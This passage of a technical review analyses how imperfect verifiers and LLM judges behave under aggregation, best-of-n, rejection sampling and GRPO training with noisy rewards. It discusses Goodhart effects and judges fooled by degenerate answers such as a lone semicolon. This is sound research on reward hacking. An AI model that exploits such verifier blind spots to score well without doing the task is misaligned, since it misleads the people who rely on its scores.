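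The effective number does matter directly for judging how certain a result is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges' votes showed a significant preference for the better responses. In one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of samples when all 1,000 votes were treated as separate observations, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

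### What better aggregation can recover

If every judge makes the same error, no way of counting their votes will correct it. But this explains only some of the panel's failures in the nine-judge study. The majority was wrong on 280 pairs, but at least one judge had the right label on 229 of them, so a better rule for combining the votes could in principle have picked the right label on those pairs.

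Kohli tried three methods of combining the judges' verdicts. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, assuming that errors are independent. It scored 70.7% on the main dataset, below the plain majority's 72.0%, as one might expect from the sheep example. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the actual majority and a simulated majority of independent judges. The third method, which set the weights using the measured correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%.

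*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The name stands for confounder-aware aggregation, where a *confounder* is a property other than quality, such as length, that influences several judges at once. The method needs no true labels. It first estimates how each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then separates these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many of them. One version assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. A second version sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent, and uses three-way patterns among the groups to estimate typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder.

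Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot responses. That figure is relative to a majority vote, a crude way to combine numerical ratings. Relative to a simple average, it was about 9%.

One of the two versions was the most accurate method on five of the other six datasets. The best result was 81.4% on a set of paired summaries, compared with 71.8% for the strongest competitor and 60.0% for a majority vote. But the versions can differ widely, so a developer needs some trusted labels to know which to use. On SHP, a set of human preferences, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%.

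CARE also reduced some shared false positives. When the whole answer was a semicolon, the majority of judges accepted it 44% of the time and CARE never did. The reduction was smaller when the answer was just the word "Solution", from 56% to 37%.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kohli argues that confounder-aware methods face the same limit as the others, but did not run CARE. CARE also used finely graded scores from small models, in which a bias towards long answers leaves a visible pattern, while Kohli's nine larger judges each gave a one-word label. CARE works only if quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If length influences them all more strongly, CARE will extract length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

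*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some gain. A weighted majority with accurate weights is the best possible rule when judges' errors are independent, but it may not be when judges share hidden factors.

The best voting rule depends on which errors the judges share, which can't be determined from the mean correlation. In the shared-verdict model with ten checks, outputs that pass all ten are 61% good, while those that pass exactly nine are almost all good, because a split vote can occur only when the checks err independently. The nine real judges, however, were right on 90.9% of unanimous pairs and 63.1% of the others, so distrusting their unanimous verdicts would be a mistake. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority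 vote becomes less accurate. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule. On each of eight datasets of factual claims, their procedure chose the plain majority.

### One check and many answers to the same question

A single checker can also repeat a mistake across several answers to the same prompt. This matters for GRPO, which compares a group of answers to one prompt. If the correct answer is a fraction that the checker cannot read, the checker may reject every correct answer in the group.

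*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* measures this in 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen2.5 model to mathematics problems. The correlation between a checker's errors on two answers from the same group (the *intraclass correlation*) was 0.53. The formula for effective votes gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70 independent verdicts per group. The correlation was near zero for answers with a percent sign or a unit, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. It was only 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace, although whitespace was a leading cause of wrong rejections in Xin's earlier audit. In a partial run with a larger model, the overall correlation was 0.66.

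Some of this correlation could arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a checker misjudges 40% of the answers to half the questions and none of the answers to the rest, with independent errors within each question. Its overall error rate is 20%, and the variance of the error rate between questions is 0.04. Dividing that variance by 0.2 × 0.8 gives an intraclass correlation of 0.25, even though no error influences another. The study does not separate this effect from the effect of answer format. It also computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, without using the human labels collected for another experiment, so 0.53 is a rough figure.

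Whatever their cause, clustered errors affect training differently from scattered ones. If a checker rejects every answer in a group of eight, including the correct ones, all eight get the same score and the group contributes nothing to training. If the same number of mistaken rejections were scattered over many groups, each group would still provide a signal, but some correct answers would get negative advantages. In the study, about 65% of groups had eight equal scores, whereas 9% to 10% would if every question had the same pass rate. Much of that difference probably arises because a model tends to solve easy problems every time and hard ones never, rather than from checker errors.

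Sampling more answers per question does not average these errors out, and neither does adding checkers that fail to read the same formats. A checker that can read those formats would help by removing the errors at their source. The clustering also makes audits less precise. With an intraclass correlation of 0.53, labelling eight answers to each of 1,000 questions gives 8,000 verdicts that estimate the checker's error rate only about as precisely as 1,700 independent ones.

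## What stronger selection does to errors

A developer can select harder by screening the surviving outputs again, or by drawing more outputs and keeping only the best. The *odds* that an output is good are the number of good outputs divided by the number of bad ones. In the running example, the odds start at 200/800 = 0.25. One check keeps 90% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones, so it multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The new odds are 1.125, so 53% of the remaining outputs are good.

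### Fresh and persistent errors

Suppose the check's errors are *fresh*: a bad output that slipped through once is no more likely than any other bad output to slip through again. Each round then multiplies the odds by 4.5, and the share of good outputs rises from 0.20 to 0.53, 0.84 and 0.96. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives the formula for a medical test that comes back positive k times in a row:

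PPV = π × TPRᵏ / (π × TPRᵏ + (1 − π) × FPRᵏ).

Four rounds of selection are enough to make 99% of the remaining outputs good. That requires odds of 99 to 1, which is 396 times the starting odds. Each round multiplies the odds by 4.5, so four rounds multiply them by about 410, but leave only 131 of the original 200 good outputs.

If the errors are *persistent*, repeating the test does not remove them. A deterministic unit test returns the same verdict on every run, so the 160 bad outputs and 180 good ones that passed the first time always pass, and the good share stays at 0.53.

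Many checks lie in between. In the last column below, a tenth of the bad outputs always pass and each of the rest passes one time in nine, so the FPR is again 0.2. The check's rejections of good outputs are fresh.

| Rounds | Fresh errors | Persistent errors | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
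| 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With mixed errors, the good share peaks after two rounds. By then the check has removed nearly all the bad outputs it ever will, but each further round rejects a tenth of the remaining good ones. After 22 rounds the good share is below 0.20, so the developer would have done better not to screen.

The three columns are identical after one round, so one verdict per output isn't enough to tell them apart. An auditor can distinguish them by running the check several times on the same labelled outputs. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* proposes this for medical tests, comparing the share of patients with repeated positive results who have the disease with the share expected if the repeats were independent.

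The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains a model on the outputs that passed, uses it to generate new ones and screens those, provided that the new model reproduces the mix it was trained on. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this loop for a simple statistical model. The verifier has its own, slightly wrong estimate of the truth, and accepts data points close enough to what that estimate predicts. Filtering helps at first because it removes noise, but the trained model eventually converges on the verifier's estimate, including its error. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. In one experiment, a small image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, but the theory predicts that such gains level off or reverse unless the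 verifier is unbiased.

### How persistent judges' errors are

Language-model judges make both kinds of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to judges 50 times and found that verdicts flip between runs. Taking the majority verdict over more runs improved reliability, with little gain beyond about 20 runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve judges on student essays and found that the fresh error, which varies from run to run, was small. Nine judges reached a conventional standard of reliability (0.80) with a single run, but each judge's scores were biased in its own direction. Averaging more runs makes such scores more precise without removing the bias.

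Using different judges helps only if they accept different wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On the MATH-500 competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Iyengar then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls:

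| | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% (0.507 to 0.534) | down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | up 3% (0.931 to 0.955) | up 7% |
| Average PPV per question | 0.717 to 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.638 |

The results differ because the effect of a majority vote on a wrong answer depends on q, the chance that a random judge accepts that answer. A vote over many calls accepts nearly every wrong answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every one with q below it. Many wrong answers in MATH-500 have q above one half, so voting made their acceptance more certain. For any one question, extra calls lower the PPV exactly when they multiply the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. That happened on 61% of MATH-500 questions, while extra calls raised the PPV on 86% of GPQA questions.

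Balayla likewise advises doctors to follow a positive result with a different test, where one exists, instead of repeating the first.

### More draws, one verdict each

Drawing more outputs is not the same as screening the same outputs again. In rejection sampling, each output gets one verdict, so the odds are multiplied by 4.5 only once. Iyengar gives the exact probability of ending up with a good output when the developer draws n outputs and picks at random among those that pass. If s is the share of all outputs that pass (0.34 in the example), it is

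PPV × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

One draw succeeds 18% of the time, four draws 43% and sixteen 53%. Further draws add almost nothing, because they make it more likely that some output passes the check without making the passing output any better. Whether the check's errors are fresh or persistent doesn't matter here, because each output is checked only once.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs. They let models resample until a solution passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then ran far more extensive tests on that solution. Weaker models had a lower PPV. For several, it was lower than the share of problems GPT-4o solved on its first attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match GPT-4o.

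In the same kind of data, Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. A weak model's wrong programs are easier to catch, as in the judge tests described earlier, but it writes so many that they still make up a larger share of its passing programs than a strong model's do.

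Extra draws can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. For a weak model and a high penalty, it was zero. This happens because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that 50% of outputs are good on the easy ones and 2% on the hard ones. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0. The example check then has a PPV of 0.82 on easy questions and 0.08 on hard ones. The first draw adds 0.086 to the average reward and the second adds 0.009, but the third subtracts 0.020. Most easy questions already have an accepted answer by then, so the third draw mainly produces wrong answers to hard ones.

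### Best-of-n and the top score

Best-of-n needs a score with more than two values, such as the number of checks passed. As n grows, at least one output almost certainly passes all three checks. Best-of-n then picks at random among the outputs that pass all three, so its accuracy approaches the PPV at the top score. This PPV is 0.96 if the three checks err independently and 0.66 if they share one verdict half the time, as in the model of correlated checks above.

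| n | Independent errors | Shared verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

With two draws, the columns are almost the same, and a developer comparing the procedures on a few hundred questions could easily miss the difference. With 64 draws, one procedure is wrong 4% of the time and the other 34%.

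A checker can be accurate on average but unreliable on the answers it scores highest. Weaver combines many weak judges and reward models into one graded score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for an answer that the judges had accepted. On GPQA, Iyengar found that the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single judge call (46% to 49%).

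### The ROC curve

A graded score can serve as many different pass/fail checks, one for each threshold. A strict threshold has a low FPR and a low TPR, and loosening it raises both. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold. If the score is the number of checks passed in the independent example, the curve starts at the origin and passes through the three rules from earlier: all-must-pass at (0.008, 0.729), majority at (0.104, 0.972) and any-may-pass at (0.488, 0.999). It ends at (1, 1), where everything is accepted.

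*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given question, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n depends only on the verifier's ROC curve and on π, the model's accuracy before selection. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, even if they are built from different components.

They also prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws if the curve is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. In the example, rejection sampling until an output passes all three checks takes 6.6 draws on average and gives an accuracy of 0.96. Best-of-7 uses slightly more draws and reaches only 0.74. In 31% of batches of seven, no output passes all three checks, so best-of-n returns one with a lower score. In other batches, it keeps drawing after finding an output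 that passes. Best-of-n does have practical advantages, since its number of draws is fixed in advance and they can all run at the same time.

Both methods reach the same limit as the number of draws grows. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the limit is

m × π / (m × π + 1 − π),

which is the earlier PPV formula with m in place of TPR/FPR. The slope is 0.729/0.008 = 91 for the independent checks and 0.8145/0.104 = 7.8 for the correlated ones, which gives the limits of 0.96 and 0.66 again. If some threshold accepts good outputs and no bad ones at all, the curve starts straight up and the limit is 1.

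The limit depends only on the strictest thresholds, while results from a few draws depend mostly on the rest of the curve. Dorner and colleagues therefore conclude that low-compute results can't predict the limit. For best-of-n, they show that almost any early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either 0 or 1. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall to 0 but could still reach 1.

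Tests of the theory used Qwen3 and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500. A verifier model scored each answer from 0 to 10. For individual questions, the curve estimated from 1,000 scored answers closely predicted the accuracy of both best-of-n and rejection sampling. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was nearly the same for every verifier up to n = 3 and then diverged. On the whole of GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at low compute but fell behind as compute increased. The proofs cover one question at a time, but rejection sampling also beat best-of-n on average over both datasets, though the margin vanished as the number of draws grew.

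Measuring the verifier's errors directly can give a better forecast than extending the early part of an accuracy curve. Iyengar estimated error rates from a labelled pilot of 32 answers per question and used them to predict the results of rejection sampling for up to 8,192 draws. With a simulated verifier, the predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy. For best-of-n with coding agents at up to 16 attempts, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3.

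The ROC curve also determines whether more draws can make best-of-n worse. When each output is either good or bad, Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen only if the curve is not concave, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are less likely to be good than some lower-scoring ones. Suppose that a scorer ranks all good outputs above ordinary bad ones, but 1% of outputs are bad and trigger a bug that gives them an even higher score. If 20% of outputs are good, best-of-n picks a good one with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ. This rises to 0.83 at 14 draws, then falls to 0.53 at 64 and 0.08 at 256.

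### Continuous scores with normal errors

Where quality is a matter of degree, such as how useful an essay is, a common model writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is an error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances a and b. The expected quality of an output with proxy score u is then

u × a / (a + b).

If quality and error have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of error, at every level of the score. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 10 outputs has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Quality and the gap between proxy score and quality both keep growing as selection gets stronger.

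This shortfall is called *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe it as the most basic way that optimizing a proxy disappoints, and an unavoidable one, since selecting for an inexact measure always selects partly for its error. It is also mild, because harder selection is still worthwhile for a developer who expects 4.58 and gets 2.29.

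### Heavy-tailed errors

Stronger selection has a different effect when very large errors are less rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors with and without heavy tails. It assumes that V and X are independent and that a developer keeps only outputs with a proxy score above a threshold t.

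If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper bound, the expected quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as t rises. But if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the selected outputs eventually falls back to the average of all outputs, even though their scores are very high.

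Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of quality and error. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality (0) with an error of 10, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderately large ones. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, average quality with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. Almost every very high score then comes from a huge error.

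*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-n selection with up to 512 draws. Quality kept rising when errors were normal, but rose and then fell when they were t-distributed with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. So, as with the ROC curve, a developer can't infer from steady gains over a modest range that selecting harder is safe.

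The available evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. If the errors were also independent of quality, harder selection should keep raising true quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

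### The independence assumption

The main objection to these theorems is that the error is unlikely to be independent of quality. A proxy usually works well for the ordinary outputs that its designers had in mind, but very high scores may come from outputs of a different kind, where the error doesn't behave like noise added to the true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal Goodhart* and give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

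If quality and error are even slightly dependent, stronger selection can stop improving quality. Kwa and colleagues consider standard normal quality and a normal error with variance 4. If the two are independent, expected quality rises by a fifth of a point for each extra point of proxy score, without limit. Now remove the error for outputs whose quality is above 1 or below −1. This makes the proxy more accurate, and the error still averages zero at every level of quality. But almost all very high scores now come from the mediocre outputs in the middle, because only their scores can be raised by error. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit is actually 1, because mediocre outputs with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. Even so, expected quality stops rising, whereas it would have kept rising with the original,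 noisier proxy.

When errors depend on quality, selection can also make the outcome worse than no selection, which is impossible in the limit when errors are independent. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They relate both forms to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the outcome also depends on how error and quality are related. In one of its examples, quality is always positive and large errors go with low quality, so selecting hard for the proxy drives quality towards zero, the worst possible value.

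The main lesson of the heavy-tail theorem is that harder selection can fail even when error is unrelated to quality. The light-tail theorem is less reassuring because it depends on an assumption that real proxies probably violate.

### Why pass/fail checks fail differently

A composite of pass/fail checks limits how large an error can be. With three checks worth one point each, the score is at most 3, so a bad output can get at most 3 points more than it deserves. The heavy-tail failure requires errors that keep growing as scores rise, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it.

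Bounded errors can still dominate a score. If a rubric has one criterion worth 50 points and twenty worth 1 point each, a false positive on the large one outweighs the other twenty combined. The bound also limits selection, because once several outputs have the maximum score, the proxy can't distinguish between them, and accuracy stays at the share of them that is good.

Shared errors are particularly harmful at this ceiling. An example is a proxy with 100 checks instead of three, again with one shared verdict half the time. When the checks err independently, a good output passes about 90 and a bad one about 20, so the score separates the two almost perfectly. But when they share a verdict, a bad output passes all 100 with probability 0.2, and then scores higher than a good output that has passed 90. As n grows, best-of-n picks only outputs with a perfect score, so its accuracy tends to the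 0.53 found earlier for an unlimited number of such checks.

A developer can measure this ceiling before relying on it. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so top-scoring outputs in a small sample come from the same distribution as those a large n would select. By labelling 100 outputs that pass all three correlated checks, a developer could estimate the ceiling of 0.66 to within about nine percentage points. Finding those outputs would take about 400 draws. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about 25 with the top score.

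## When random errors only slow training

When best-of-n uses many draws, its accuracy depends on the proxy's errors at its highest scores. Training changes the policy in small steps, so its effect depends on all the outputs the policy currently produces.

### The covariance condition

Suppose the policy produces output y with probability p(y), and let U(y) be the output's proxy score and V(y) its true quality. Their averages under the policy are Ū and V̄. A small step of size ε multiplies each probability by 1 + ε(U(y) − Ū), where subtracting Ū keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1. The new average quality is

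Σ p(y) V(y) (1 + ε(U(y) − Ū)) = V̄ + ε × (average of UV − Ū × V̄) = V̄ + ε × Cov(U, V).

The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average scores tend to have above-average quality. So a small step improves the true outcome exactly when proxy scores and true quality are positively correlated under the current policy, and worsens it when they are negatively correlated.

For one pass/fail check and outputs that are either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), the average of UV is π × TPR, Ū is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and V̄ is π. Substituting these gives

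Cov(U, V) = π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR) = π(1 − π)J.

In the running example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.112. The two shares can't be negative, so whether a step helps depends on the sign of J.

The condition covers only one step, so training keeps working only while the covariance stays positive. Random errors keep it positive because J stays the same whatever the policy produces, but errors that depend on the output can turn it negative. In the earlier example of a scorer with a bug, suppose good outputs score 1, ordinary bad outputs score 0, and the 1% of outputs that trigger the bug score 2. The covariance starts at 0.156, so the first steps help. But the buggy outputs gain probability fastest, and once the average score passes 1, good outputs score below average and every further step makes them rarer.

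For a weighted sum of checks, the total covariance with the truth is the sum of each check's weight times its own covariance with the truth. With redundant checks, this total is π(1 − π) times the weighted sum of their J values. A check with weight 1 and a J of 0.7 can't offset one with weight 3 and a J of −0.3, because 0.7 − 0.9 is negative. Correlation between the checks' errors doesn't affect the total. Three one-point checks from the running example have a total covariance of 0.336 whether they err independently or share a verdict half the time, although best-of-n with many draws was far less accurate when they shared verdicts.

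The same formula works for distinct checks if the developer measures each check's error rates against the overall outcome instead of the check's own requirement. In the earlier example with three requirements, each check has a J of 0.7 for its own requirement. Measured against the overall outcome, its J is 0.50 when the policy meets each requirement 30% of the time, but only 0.26 when it meets each one 90% of the time, because most bad outputs then meet that check's requirement.

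GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so the covariance has to be positive within prompts. For example, a judge might accept every answer to easy questions, where 80% of answers are right, and reject every answer to hard questions, where 20% are right. With equally many answers of each kind, the pooled TPR is 0.8 and the pooled FPR is 0.2, which gives a fairly high J of 0.6. But all the answers to any one question get the same score, so the policy learns nothing.

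### A model of GRPO with two outcomes

Rad and colleagues work out what this means for a whole training run. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt, and a single parameter z sets the share of bad answers, b = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The average rewards of good and bad answers differ by J. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average difference in advantage is J/σ.

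An update changes z in proportion to this difference times b(1 − b), because the algorithm can only compare good and bad answers when the policy produces both. A change in z then changes b by another factor of b(1 − b). With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]².

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, which leaves three cases:

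- J above zero: the bad share falls towards 0.
- J equal to zero: the bad share has no tendency to move either way.
- J below zero: the bad share rises towards 1.

Rad and colleagues summarize the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that an imperfect check with a positive J leads to the same end point as a perfect one, but more slowly. The exception is a prompt for which the policy never gives a good answer. Then b is 1 from the start, and the policy can't learn from any check, however accurate.

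The check in the running example passes 34% of the starting outputs, so σ is 0.47 and the difference in advantage is 1.48. For a perfect check, σ is 0.40 and the difference is 2.5. Training therefore begins at 59% of the speed it would have with a perfect check.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a check with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. This rule of thumb leaves out σ and underestimates the steps needed late in training. In the running example, solving the equation shows that the check needs about 1.5 times as many steps as a perfect one to reach 90% good answers, and 2.5 times as many to reach 99%. A perfect check gives a rare bad answer in an otherwise good group a large negative advantage, but with false negatives many good answers fail too, so the bad answer's advantage is less negative. After a long time t, the share of bad answers shrinks like 1/t²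 without false negatives, but only like 1/t with them.

A fuller version of the model allows several kinds of good answer and several kinds of bad one. The sign of J still determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is positive, the kind of good answer that was most common at the start gradually displaces the others, so the policy becomes more accurate but less varied.

### Random flips in code generation

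To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and corrupted the test verdicts at random. They measured how many of 594 other problems Qwen solved on its first attempt. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, using groups of eight. Before training, Qwen solved about 12.8% of the problems.

| J | FPR | TPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 20.8% |
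| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The second row has the error rates of the running example, and training with them raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards. The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as expected from the equation. Even a slightly negative J cut accuracy from 12.8% to almost zero. The experiment is much weaker evidence for "rate, not fate", because all the runs stopped after two passes through the data. Accuracy was still rising with noisy rewards, but it is unknown whether it would have reached the 20.8% achieved with clean rewards.

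In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives slow training more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with the long-run rates of 1/t² and 1/t, but those rates predict the opposite, since the check with only false positives has the faster one. The standard deviation σ offers a better explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the check with only false negatives passes about 4% of outputs, so σ is 0.19. The check with only false positives passes 74%, so σ is 0.44. With very large groups, dividing the same J by the smaller σ gives an initial speed 2.3 times as high. With groups of eight, the same model gives a speed only about 1.25 times as high, because 73% of groups under the check with only false negatives contain no pass and contribute nothing.

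This explanation implies that the order reverses for a policy that already succeeds most of the time. At 87% accuracy, the check with only false positives has the smaller σ and trains the policy faster. So false positives are not always worse than false negatives, even when errors are purely random.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues' experiments used no such penalty. When they add one to the equation, training no longer reduces the bad share to zero. The share settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so noise now affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

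If the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, training with a penalty of strength β settles where the odds of a good answer equal the starting odds times e^(J/β). If 20% of answers are good at the start and β = 0.25, the final share is 93% with a perfect check and 80% with the running example's check. With β = 0.05, both exceed 99.9%. In this idealized model, noise therefore lowers the final accuracy noticeably only if β is large relative to J.

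*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for standard GRPO. For any fixed penalty and positive J, the resting accuracy is strictly lower with noisy rewards than with clean ones, but still higher than the starting model's.

### Flipping whole questions

In other experiments, random noise did surprisingly little damage. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward. They used no KL penalty and, for each question, inverted the rewards of all four sampled answers with a fixed probability.

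When rewards are flipped on 40% of questions, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B performed much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and with 30% flips its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0, although J was still 0.4.

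Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how flips are grouped. They trained models on MBPP, where the reward is the share of three unit tests that a program passes, and inverted verdicts with a probability of 10% in four different ways. The table gives the highest average reward on 90 held-out problems, measured with the true test results:

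| What one flip inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every verdict in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts on the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every verdict on one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One verdict on one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that hit a whole group reduced performance by about one point at most, while flips within a group reduced it by three to five. Most of the within-group settings ran only once or twice, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

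Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the clean one, which is J. If all the programs in a group are equally good, they remain tied after the flip and the group still contributes nothing.

Individual flips break such ties. With pass/fail rewards and a 10% flip rate, at least one program fails by mistake in 57% of groups of eight correct programs. If exactly one fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is as correct as the others. These mistakes average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier, and they become more common as the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected individual flips merely to slow convergence, so they flipped whole questions.

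Even whole-group errors with the same J can produce different signals. Suppose a checker rejects all the correct answers in a group with probability 0.2 and, independently, accepts all the wrong ones with probability 0.2. Its J is 0.6, the same as that of a checker that flips every verdict in 20% of groups. By Plesner and colleagues' formula, the first checker reverses the advantages in 4% of groups and erases them in 32%, while the second reverses them in 20% and erases none. Both give the same average signal, but erased groups add less noise than reversed ones.

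With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average reward late in training was within one point of the clean runs at rates up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40% upwards. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these runs can't establish that 20% noise is harmless. Plesner and colleagues also left the deduction for failing to put the program in a code block uncorrupted, so the models could learn that part of the reward at any flip rate.

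### Larger losses from individual flips

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the reward of each answer independently and trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
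| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
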